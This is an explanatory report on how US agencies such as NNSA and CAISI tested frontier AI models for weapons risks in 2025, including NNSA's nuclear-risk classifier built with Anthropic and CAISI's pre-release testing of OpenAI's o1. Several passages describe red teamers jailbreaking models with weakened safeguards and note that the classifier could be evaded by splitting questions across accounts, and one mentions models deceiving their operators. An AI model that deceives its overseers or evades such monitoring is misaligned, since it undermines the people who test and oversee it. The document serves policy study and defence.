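# National-security partnerships as the US channel for AI developers' dangerous-capability findings in 2025

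## The findings, the federal offices and the policy background

For all but the first three weeks of 2025, US companies had no federal legal duty to report finding that their newest AI model could help someone build a weapon. Some shared such findings anyway through security partnerships, voluntary arrangements in which a developer gives a federal security or standards agency access to its models or findings. The two most important involved the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The NNSA, the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear weapons and works against proliferation, helped the developer Anthropic build a classifier, an automated system that labels conversations as concerning or benign. CAISI had testing agreements with developers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI are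 among the few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

### What counts as a finding

A dangerous-capability finding is evidence, usually from a developer's own tests, that a model could give someone real help in causing serious harm, such as by building a weapon or carrying out a major cyberattack. The weapons are mostly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, which officials group together as CBRN. Help counts as real if it lets a person do something they could not do, or could not do nearly as fast, without the model. A model that recites a textbook adds little, because libraries and search engines already offer plenty of chemistry and nuclear physics.

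Question sets are the cheapest way to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Specialists write a few hundred questions, for instance on why a virus culture has failed, and a program gives them to the model and scores the answers. The developer can rerun the set on every new version and compare the scores with those of human experts. A high score shows that the model has knowledge, but not that it can guide someone through months of laboratory work.

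In expert red teaming, experts deliberately try to get harmful output from a model. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), a law firm's summary, gives the definition from President Biden's order of that year: "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In practice, a biologist or a weapons physicist holds long conversations with the model, rephrases the requests it refuses, and judges whether its answers are correct, so the results depend a good deal on who does the testing.

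Trials with novices come closest to measuring how much a model helps people. The developer recruits people without relevant training, gives half of them the model and the other half only the internet, and sets everyone the same task, such as writing a plan for acquiring a pathogen. Experts grade the plans without knowing who had the model. If, in a hypothetical trial, people with the model averaged 50 points out of 100 and the others averaged 25, the model would have doubled the novices' scores, and the developer would have to decide whether that crossed its own threshold for danger. These trials are slow and usually small, and the task is always a substitute because developers can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon.

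Any of these methods can understate what a model knows, because a model may refuse a question it could answer. Developers therefore often give government testers versions with reduced or no safeguards, a practice described by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI.

A misalignment finding, unlike a dangerous-capability finding, is evidence that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving its operators. The two problems can occur separately, since an obedient model could help a poisoner and a model that lies to its testers may know nothing about nerve agents. The distinction affects who can use the evidence. A weapons scientist can judge whether a model's answer about a bomb is right, but no agency has secret information that would settle whether a model is deceiving its developer. The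 developer holds most of the relevant material, such as training records and logs of the model's reasoning. The two categories sometimes overlap. Testers can measure a model's ability to self-replicate or run an attack unaided, but these capabilities worry people largely because of what a misaligned model might do with them.

### The offices that could receive one

NNSA has knowledge that no company can lawfully acquire by itself. Much of the information needed to judge a model's answers about weapon design is Restricted Data, the legal category for secret nuclear-weapons information under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. A developer whose staff lack clearances cannot check whether such answers are correct, so it can suspect that a model has a dangerous nuclear capability but can hardly confirm it. In the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security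 Mission* (2024), Jill Hruby, then NNSA's administrator, argued that no other federal agency combines science and national security in the same way, and pointed to the technical power of the national laboratories. In biology, by contrast, much of the sensitive knowledge is in open journals, and a company can hire virologists.

CAISI's main skill is testing AI. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* describes a staff of scientists with expertise in machine learning and cybersecurity. The office was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), with almost the same remit.

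CAISI draws on other agencies' knowledge of weapons through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* dates the group to November 20, 2024 and lists its first members as the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies took part. The members build tests together, carry out joint red teaming and pass on the results. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), one of the taskforce's goals is to distribute findings to national-security agencies for use in their own missions, so a company that gives CAISI access to its model may in effect be informing many other agencies as well.

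The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence and protects classified networks, knows how capable attackers break into computers. Its AI Security Center, which now appears as the *Super Intelligence Security Center*, works with industry from inside the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center and uses NSA's threat intelligence.

The obvious recipient at Homeland Security was the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which Congress established in 2018. The office described its task as safeguarding the country from CBRN threats in testimony for the House Homeland Security Committee's *Securing our Nation from WMDs* (2024). In April 2025 its former head warned, in The Hill's *The US can't afford to dismantle DHS's Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*, that the government might shut it down. The department also contains the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure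 Security Agency (CISA), which helps the operators of power grids, hospitals and similar services defend themselves.

### Regulators and partners

None of these offices regulated AI developers in 2025. A regulator has legal powers to demand a company's records, publish what it learns and penalise a company that refuses or lies, whereas a security partner can do only what an agreement allows. For example, according to the NIST update, developers waive their terms of service in their agreements with CAISI so that government testers may jailbreak the models, meaning trick them past their safeguards. Without that waiver, a federal scientist probing a model for weapons knowledge could be breaching their contract as a customer.

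A partner also has no recourse when a company declines to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises this problem with the voluntary review that President Trump set up by executive order in June 2026, noting that the government may have gaps in its coverage if major developers stay out. The 2025 arrangements had the same problem.

### From the 2023 order to the 2024 memorandum

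For a time, the federal government claimed a regulator's power to demand information. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, directing the Commerce Secretary in Section 4.2 to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute on industry and national defence, to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", roughly the largest general-purpose models with potential for serious misuse. The White House set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data.

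Companies above the threshold had to report the results of their red teaming on an ongoing basis, as well as how they protected the models from theft. Until NIST wrote guidance, the order named four subjects:

- lowering the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors
- discovering and exploiting software vulnerabilities
- using software to influence real or virtual events
- self-replication

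This interim list omits nuclear and chemical weapons, although another section required the Energy Department to build tools for testing AI models' capabilities in both areas. The reports went to the government, and section 4.2 did not provide for publishing them.

A year later Biden divided the testing among agencies. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25 and dated October 24, 2024, contained these assignments:

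| Office | Risks to test | Setting | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce, through the AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) | Cyber, biological, chemical, system autonomy | Unclassified | Test at least two unreleased frontier models within 180 days |
| NSA, through its AI Security Center | Offensive cyber | Classified | Develop the capability within 120 days |
| Energy, through NNSA | Nuclear and radiological | Classified and unclassified, with Restricted Data | Seek to develop the capability within 120 days; complete first evaluations within 180 |
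| Energy, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute | Chemical and biological | Classified | Write a roadmap within 210 days |

Homeland Security was to supply threat information for the chemical and biological work and help interpret results. The Energy Department also had 270 days to start a pilot project with facilities for classified tests in those two fields.

NNSA's assignment was the most detailed. It covered automated evaluations and human-led red teaming, with an initial evaluation due within 30 days of receiving a model. The agency had to test models in largely unmodified form and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is extra training that might bring out abilities the original version does not show.

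The memorandum also required any agency that tested a model to share the results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days. If an agency concluded that a model could do significant harm to public safety, the institute would tell the developer. The institute and the Energy Department would each report to the president at least once a year. All of this depended on developers choosing to take part. The White House described Commerce's testing as "subject to private sector cooperation", and the agencies' classified tests were also voluntary.

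### What changed in 2025

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists the 2023 order among 78 revocations. It also gave the National Security Advisor 45 days to review every national security memorandum from the Biden administration and recommend which to rescind.

NSM-25 outlasted that review. A speaker on Just Security's 2025 podcast episode *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape* said it was still in place, and Trump rescinded it only on June 5, 2026, through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The replacement is mostly about adopting AI for military and intelligence use, and its unclassified text does not assign any office to test models for nuclear, chemical or biological risk.

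The 2024 assignments were therefore formally in force throughout 2025, but it is much harder to establish whether the agencies carried them all out. Every deadline in the table fell between late February and late May, after the change of administration, and some of the institute's tasks built on guidelines that the revoked order had called for. The reports were to go to the president and other agencies, so the lack of public mention of them is little evidence of whether they were completed.

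On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Despite this combative language, the statement gave CAISI the same role that NSM-25 had given the institute, in much the same terms. CAISI would be industry's primary point of contact in the government, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security.

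Paulo Carvao, by contrast, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics* (Carvao, 2025). The texts partly support this reading. Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". System autonomy, which NSM-25 had named alongside those three, was dropped, as were risks to civil rights and privacy. The words "such as" allow for other subjects but don't require them. The statement mentions covert, malicious behaviour by AI systems as something to look for in foreign adversaries' products. Little had therefore changed for a developer with a worrying result about pathogens, but one with evidence that its own model deceived its operators could no longer point to a line in the office's published remit that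 plainly covered such a finding.

The White House's *AI Action Plan* (2025) followed on July 23. It recommended that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier systems for national-security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers", together with agencies expert in cyber and CBRNE (CBRN plus explosives) risks. It also recommended that CAISI examine adversaries' systems for backdoors and other malicious behaviour, and keep its national-security tests up to date with help from security agencies and research institutions. Part of the reasoning was that American models lead, so their risks are likely to preview what foreign adversaries will soon have. This gives the government a reason to test the models even if it never means to restrict their release.

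These were recommendations to agencies and put no duty on any company. They also left it slightly unclear which agency would handle nuclear weapons, because CBRNE includes them and NSM-25, still in force, had reserved that field for the Energy Department. In practice the department seems to have kept it, since the NIST update of March 2026 lists cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, but not nuclear ones, as the subjects of CAISI's national-security evaluations.

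## How the nuclear security agency and Anthropic built a nuclear-risk classifier

Anthropic runs its own tests of whether its Claude models could help someone make a biological weapon, but it leaves the nuclear tests to NNSA. Anthropic explained this in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the testing and safety report it published with those models in May 2025. NNSA evaluates the models and gives the company summary results and advice. In August 2025 Anthropic announced the classifier that came out of that work.

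### Why a company cannot test this risk alone

Federal regulations define Restricted Data very broadly, as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. Data stays in this category until the government removes it, which section 142 of the Atomic Energy Act allows if the data can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security".

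The definition does not depend on who produced the data. Lawyers therefore describe nuclear weapons information as "born secret", because it is classified from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out at home. *AI “Born Secret”?*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, applies this doctrine to language models and argues that a model that writes instructions for a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled them entirely from public sources.

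The main precedent is *United States v. Progressive*, a 1979 case in which a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine from publishing an article, based on unclassified material, about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on the doctrine, and how it applies to AI is still debated. Princeton CITP also notes that the Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer if they suspected that its model had disclosed such information. This power is stronger than any in a security partnership, but it is not a reporting duty, because officials must suspect a disclosure before they can use it.

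A developer's uncleared testers can't tell a correct answer about weapon design from a wrong one stated confidently. A set of test questions would not help, because the answer key would itself be Restricted Data. Hiring a retired weapons designer as a red teamer would not solve the problem either. The designer might recognise a correct answer, but confirming it to an uncleared employer would disclose the secret. A trial with novices would need graders with the same knowledge.

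Companies can lawfully obtain some Restricted Data through access permits, which the Energy Department issues to private parties mainly for civil uses of atomic energy. Under the eCFR, permit holders must follow the Act and the department's rules on safeguarding the data. The permits suit a firm that designs reactor fuel much better than one that wants to check whether a chatbot's description of a bomb is correct. Even with every necessary clearance, a company would have a classified finding that it could not show to most of its engineers or build openly into a product.

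### From red teaming to a list of warning signs

Anthropic has given two starting dates for its work with NNSA. Its May 2025 system card dates the formal partnership to February 2024, but its August 2025 account of the classifier says the partnership began "last April". Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported in November 2024 that NNSA had been red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April of that year, which largely explains the difference. Most likely the two sides agreed to work together in February 2024 and NNSA started testing in April. "Last April" must then mean April 2024, sixteen months before the August account.

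The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had been testing Anthropic's models for six months when NSM-25, an October 2024 memorandum, assigned the agency to test AI models for nuclear risks.

NNSA's staff worked in a secure environment. Anthropic told Axios that it believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret setting. It used an existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use. The secure setting matters because a specialist's questions can reveal as much as the answers. If a weapons physicist keeps asking about one property of one material, anyone reading the log learns that the property matters. On a classified system, the physicist can ask freely and compare the replies with what the government knows, without sending the exchange through the developer's ordinary servers.

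The pilot moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ran until February 2025, so NNSA was still testing that model months after Anthropic released it to the public in June 2024. Testing after release can improve later safeguards, but it is not a pre-deployment evaluation. In November 2024, Axios wrote that it was unclear whether safety-testing partnerships of this kind would survive the change of administration, but this one continued at least through 2025.

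After about a year of red teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators, which help distinguish conversations about weapons development from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Neither organisation's public account includes the list. To give an invented example, a series of questions about getting enrichment equipment past export controls would deserve attention, but a question about how a power station controls its chain reaction would not.

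NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it, but Anthropic did not name the level. US law has a category for sensitive material that falls short of Restricted Data, called Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information. PolicyRisk, a reference site on regulation, describes it as covering weapons information that still poses proliferation risks. Whatever the level was, the restriction probably weakened the list. Some warning signs must themselves be secret, because including them would reveal which technical problems matter most. NNSA would have had to leave those out or describe them vaguely, and they may be among the strongest signs.

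### Building a classifier without sharing secrets or users' conversations

Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into software that labels nuclear conversations as they happen. The company compares it to an email spam filter. The software classifies the text of a conversation without independent information about the user. This is a limitation because, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) pointed out, a developer can struggle to tell a legitimate researcher from someone trying to learn how to build a bomb.

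The two sides then had to check that the classifier worked, and each held something that it could not give the other. NNSA had classified knowledge, and Anthropic had its customers' conversations. Anthropic called bridging this gap the hardest part of the project, harder than the technical work. Their solution was synthetic data, meaning artificial prompts written for the purpose:

1. NNSA supplied some example prompts.
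2. Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some benign, each with an expected label.
3. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA.
4. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores agreed with the expected labels and gave feedback.
5. Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

The procedure let NNSA correct Anthropic's mistakes without explaining the physics behind each correction, and Anthropic did not have to give the agency real user conversations. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the company had generated the prompts, rather than taking them from users, to protect privacy (*Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*).

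NNSA supplied the indicators and the example prompts and also checked the results, so a high score shows that the classifier has learned NNSA's idea of a suspicious conversation. It is much weaker evidence that real proliferators talk that way. Someone who knew the subject could break a project into dull engineering questions and spread them over several weeks or accounts, and a test made of single artificial exchanges would be poor evidence of the classifier's chance of catching that person.

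In the nuclear partnership, the developer supplies the model, the government makes the finding, and the developer learns only part of it. This is almost the reverse of reporting under Biden's revoked order, which had developers test their own models and tell the government what they found. Anthropic's real choice was whether to let NNSA examine its model, since it had no means of making a complete nuclear finding itself and so could hardly have withheld one.

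### The August 2025 test

Anthropic reported that, in a preliminary test on synthetic prompts, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, wrongly flagged none of the benign ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. FedScoop put the number of prompts at more than 300. Anthropic did not publish how many were harmful and how many benign, but the split can be estimated from its percentages.

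The classifier raised no false alarms, so every error was a harmful prompt that it missed. These misses made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful (0.038 ÷ 0.052 ≈ 0.73). In a set of 300, that would be roughly 219 harmful prompts and 81 benign ones.

The classifier raised no false alarms on 81 benign conversations, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be well above zero. If it wrongly flagged a proportion *f* of benign conversations, the chance of its passing 81 in a row would be (1 − *f*)⁸¹, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 3.6%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test therefore could not exclude a rate of up to about 3.6%, or roughly one benign conversation in 28.

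The figure of 300 is rounded, and the true total must have been slightly different. With exactly 300 prompts, 11 errors would give an accuracy of 96.3% and 12 would give 96.0%, so no number of errors gives the reported 96.2%. The smallest sets above 300 that reproduce Anthropic's percentages have 12 misses and between 312 and 320 prompts. One of them has 231 harmful prompts and 84 benign ones, 315 in all, which puts the upper limit on the false-alarm rate at 3.5%. The reported figures are therefore consistent with one another and with FedScoop's count, and the correction barely changes the estimate.

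The detection rate is also uncertain. The classifier missed 12 of 231 harmful prompts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 97%. These intervals account only for sampling error and assume that the test prompts resemble those the classifier will later receive. They also assume that Anthropic kept the test prompts separate from its training prompts. Anthropic does not make clear whether it did, but it describes repeated rounds of adjustment after feedback. If the prompts used for the final score had already guided those adjustments, the score would be somewhat inflated.

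### What rare misuse does to these figures

Anthropic's headline figure, 96% accuracy, is the share of all test prompts that the classifier labelled correctly, not the share of flagged prompts that were harmful. Every prompt it flagged in the test was harmful, partly because nearly three-quarters of all the prompts were. Real conversations about nuclear subjects come mostly from students, engineers, patients, novelists and people who have just read the news, so a smaller share of the conversations flagged in real use may be dangerous.

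Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects are concerning. A classifier that catches 94.8% of concerning conversations will flag 9 or 10 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will produce about 1,000 false alarms, and a reviewer will have to read more than a hundred flagged conversations for each concerning one. The classifier's accuracy would still be 99%, but a program that never flagged anything would reach 99.99%, so accuracy is a poor way to judge such a system.

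Small differences in the false-alarm rate, much too small for the August test to measure, greatly change the results. The table uses the same invented traffic. Its last column shows how many benign prompts the classifier would have to process without a false alarm to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence.

| True false-alarm rate | False alarms in 100,000 conversations | Share of flags that are real | Benign test prompts needed |
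|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 3,600 | about 1 in 380 | about 80 |
| 1% | 1,000 | about 1 in 106 | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 100 | about 1 in 12 | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 10 | about 1 in 2 | about 30,000 |

Anthropic's test, with about 80 benign prompts, was close to the first row. To show that half of the classifier's flags would be real under these assumptions, the company would have needed a few hundred times as many benign prompts. The classifier may well be that good, and its false-positive rate should be much lower across all Claude traffic than on nuclear subjects, since a request for a recipe or a spreadsheet formula contains nothing it could mistake for weapons work.

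False alarms matter less in a system that monitors conversations than in one that blocks answers. A mistaken block can keep an engineering student from doing coursework, while a mistaken flag mainly takes up a reviewer's time and intrudes somewhat on the user's privacy. In 2025 Anthropic described the classifier as a monitoring tool and an experimental addition to its safeguards.

### What happened on live traffic

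By the time of the announcement, Anthropic had deployed the classifier on part of Claude's traffic. Axios called it "a limited amount", and the company gave no percentage. Anthropic wrote that real conversations were "more complex and surprising" than the synthetic ones but that the classifier still performed well.

When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons back into the headlines, people asked Claude about them, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. The August test had recorded no false positives, but the synthetic prompts did not represent this type of benign conversation well, and it appeared almost as soon as the classifier was used on real conversations. Such errors are likely to come in bursts, because a crisis can lead many people to use the same alarming words with a chatbot in the same week, while the number of people trying to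 build a bomb hardly changes.

Anthropic caught these mistakes with a further step called hierarchical summarisation, in which software reviews many flagged conversations together. A single question about how quickly a country could enrich uranium may look suspicious, but it looks like curiosity about current events when reviewed with dozens of similar questions from the same few days. Anthropic reported that the grouped review correctly identified the exchanges as harmless.

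If this second step dismissed 99% of the 1,000 false alarms in the invented traffic above and kept 95% of the real cases, a human reviewer would have a manageable load of about 10 false alarms and 9 real cases. Two mediocre filters can work well together if they make mistakes on different conversations. These percentages are assumptions, and Anthropic has not published the real ones. The grouped review could also make mistakes, such as dismissing someone with bad intentions whose questions resembled everyone else's during a crisis.

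Anthropic also reported that the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts from some of its own red teamers, who were carrying out routine tests and did not know it was running. This is better evidence than another round of synthetic prompts, because the testers had no reason to choose prompts that the classifier would recognise. But they were still professionals trying to look dangerous, and Anthropic did not say how many of their prompts the classifier missed. The company described no case of a real user seeking help with a weapon, which may only reflect how rare such users are or a reluctance to discuss them.

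Both examples suggest that the classifier can recognise concerning material outside the laboratory and that it needs a second check. Neither gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate in use. To show those rates, Anthropic would have to publish how many conversations were screened, how many were flagged, and how many of those reviewers judged to be real, and estimate what the classifier missed from a random sample of unflagged conversations.

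### What Anthropic has disclosed about NNSA's findings

None of the published figures cover what NNSA found about Claude itself. The 94.8% measures only the classifier's performance, which could be good or bad regardless of how much useful information about weapons the model can provide.

Anthropic's system cards cover its models' nuclear abilities in one short passage that has barely changed. In May 2025 Anthropic wrote that it did not publish the results of NNSA's evaluations, that they informed its safety measures, and that NNSA shared "only high-level metrics and guidance" with the company. It repeated this in the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The three successive models have very different abilities in other fields, but their nuclear entries are practically the same, so an outside reader cannot tell from them whether the risk rose, fell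 or stayed the same.

For biological weapons, by contrast, the May 2025 card describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days planning how to acquire one. Those with only the internet averaged 25% on the graders' scale, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic compared this 2.5-fold improvement with its threshold, concluded that it could not rule out a dangerous level of help, and released the model with stricter safeguards. Outsiders can dispute the trial's size, its scoring or the threshold, but they have no comparable information about nuclear weapons, even though the company's threshold at the time covered all four CBRN categories.

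NNSA chooses what to send Anthropic, and Anthropic chooses not to publish what it receives. The company may therefore know little more than whether a model is above or below some line, and not which answers put it there. This is enough to decide whether to add a safeguard, and NNSA's guidance evidently helped with the design of one. But it would be a poor basis for explaining to a sceptic why the safeguard was necessary, and some specialists doubt that a chatbot could bring anyone much closer to a nuclear weapon.

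The decision to build a classifier is only weak evidence that NNSA found something worrying. Monitoring is a sensible precaution for a company whose models improve every few months, and it can catch a person with dangerous intentions even if the model would give them useless answers. Anthropic's continued release of models is also weak evidence that NNSA found nothing serious, because the voluntary partnership did not give the agency a veto.

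In February 2026 Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary policy under which it assesses catastrophic risks. The thresholds still name chemical and biological weapons, and the weapons assessments in the system cards for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) likewise cover chemical and biological risks. The policy also states that catastrophic risks are not the only ones the company considers important, so the change does not show that nuclear testing stopped. But the nuclear results, which were already unpublished, no longer correspond to a named threshold in the company's main risk policy.

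In May 2025 Anthropic ran no chemical evaluations of its own and relied on government institutes, much as it relied on NNSA for nuclear risk. But for Mythos Preview, it had two experts in chemical weapons synthesis red team the model and published a summary of their conclusions, an option it did not have for nuclear weapons.

### Sharing the method with other developers

Anthropic promised to share its approach to the classifier with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which the main AI developers exchange safety information. It hoped the approach would become a blueprint for any developer willing to work with NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the classifier.

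The software may be easy to reproduce, since a competitor with the indicators and the synthetic prompts could train a similar classifier in a short time. It would still have to adapt the system to its own users, decide who reviews the flags, and build something like the grouped review that corrected the errors over Middle East news. The classifier also would not show whether the competitor's own model contained dangerous knowledge. To find that out, NNSA would have to repeat its testing in a secure environment, with cleared specialists and months of conversation with each new model.

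The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes a programme in which member companies and outside nuclear security experts develop a shared understanding of nuclear and radiological threats and how to test for and reduce them. It names no developer that has adopted Anthropic's classifier. However, a company could be using the method without any public sign of it, because the Forum releases material from the programme only after experts have reviewed it. The Forum does this because publications about AI and nuclear threats might help or encourage someone to cause harm.

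It is also unclear whether other developers have their own testing arrangements with NNSA. The 2024 memorandum was not limited to one company, and it allowed classified evaluations that neither side would have to announce. Only Anthropic's partnership has a detailed public account, and most of it comes from Anthropic. If NNSA did not test the other leading models in 2025, a user flagged by Claude's classifier could have put the same questions to a competitor's model, even though no one with access to classified nuclear information had examined that model's nuclear knowledge.

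## What the Commerce Department's voluntary testing agreements provide

CAISI's agreements with developers cover more companies and subjects than NNSA's work with Anthropic. In 2025 they included at least Anthropic and OpenAI, and they let government scientists examine a new model for cyber, biological and chemical dangers before its public release. The agreements gave CAISI no power to delay a release or require a fix, so their value depends on what the companies share and how they respond to the results.

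### The August 2024 memoranda

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on August 29, 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release. It would also work with the companies on research into how to measure capabilities and safety risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart, now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark welcomed the chance to have the institute "rigorously test our models before widespread deployment".

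As described, the agreements don't require a company to report what its own tests have found. President Biden's 2023 executive order required this until January 2025, so for a few months companies reported their own results under the order while the government ran its own tests under the agreements. After that, only the government testing remained, and companies could choose whether to share their results.

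A memorandum of understanding usually records what two parties intend to do and rarely creates duties a court would enforce. NIST summarised these two memoranda in its announcement but did not reproduce them, so several basic terms are unclear, including which models count as "major", how long testers get with each one, who may publish the results and how either side can withdraw.

### Renegotiation and the 2026 extension

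By May 2026 the Commerce Department had renegotiated both agreements. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the new versions reflect the Commerce Secretary's directions to CAISI and the AI Action Plan of July 2025. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson said the partnerships are "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", so their legal form has not changed. NIST gives no date for the new terms, but they almost certainly do not predate the plan. The tests the two companies made public in September 2025 had mostly started before the plan was released, and probably ran under the original terms.

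The changes in substance are harder to establish because the public has only the two announcements to compare. The 2024 announcement covered safety risks, ways to reduce them and cooperation with the British institute. The 2026 one dropped any mention of that institute and covered national-security capabilities and the state of international AI competition. This matches CAISI's wider change of direction. In March, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre: spreading AI through the US economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries.

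The agreements now also support testing in classified environments. As in NNSA's nuclear work with Anthropic, specialists can draw on classified information there, but the company may receive only part of the results.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow for testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. Press accounts disagree on which companies had earlier agreements that were renegotiated. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* treats the renegotiated agreements as those of the three companies, which would mean that they already had agreements. The trade outlet MeriTalk took them to be those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and both NIST's wording and the spokesperson's remark to Axios fit that reading better. If MeriTalk is right, Google DeepMind and xAI had no announced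 testing agreement at any point in 2025, although they may have shared models with CAISI informally.

Later in May, the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the three new agreements without explanation, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Two of the article's sources said CAISI's testing was continuing, so the removal probably did not end the agreements.

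### How a test works

The best-documented example is the American and British institutes' test of o1, a model OpenAI released on December 5, 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, published thirteen days later, describes the whole procedure.

OpenAI began by giving both institutes access to the unreleased model for a limited period. Developers often supply models with reduced safeguards for such tests. Anthropic has done this and has also provided series of versions with different levels of protection. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, provided so that testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences.

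Anthropic also gave the testers descriptions of how its safeguards work, records of known weaknesses, internal reports and live scores from its classifiers. Testers learn much more from each attempt with the scores, which show whether a new wording came closer to getting through even if the system blocked it. The internal reports are one way a developer's own findings can reach the government under a testing agreement.

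Experts from other agencies then help with the testing. For o1, specialists from the NSA and CISA helped with the cyber tests, and those from the National Institutes of Health and Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. CAISI now organises this kind of help through the TRAINS Taskforce.

The testers gave o1 sets of questions. In most cases, another model graded the answers and a person checked the grades. The testers also ran o1 as an agent, which could use software tools and take a series of steps towards a goal, while scientists watched it work and probed its limits. They gave the same tasks to four older models, including two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to see how much more o1 could do than models already available to the public.

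The tests showed little improvement in o1 over older models. Of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, o1 solved 18 (45%) and the best older model solved 14 (35%). With so few challenges, chance alone could move a score of 45% by about 15 percentage points in either direction. Three of the 18 were cryptography problems that none of the older models had solved, which is somewhat better evidence of a new ability than the totals. The British institute used a different set of challenges, and o1 solved 36% of its "apprentice" tasks, compared with 46% for the best older model. In biology, o1 was about level with the others on multiple-choice research questions and did better when the testers connected it to bioinformatics software.

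The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The testers worked around these faults, but NIST warned that a better-optimised version might score higher on many of the tests. Any test before release risks understating a model's abilities in this way, because developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch. NIST called the findings preliminary and noted the limited time and resources available.

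The institutes' formal role ended when they gave OpenAI their findings, before the release. NIST writes that the agreements drive "voluntary product improvements", and the company decides whether to make any. According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI. NIST records no change that OpenAI made because of the o1 tests, though there may have been nothing to change, since the model turned out roughly as capable as its predecessors.

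Testing is meant to teach the government what the models can do, as well as to improve products. The UK's AI Security Institute describes its work with developers as serving both purposes. Outsiders can sometimes see that a product was fixed, but rarely whether a test improved an official's decision, so the public record probably understates what the agreements achieve.

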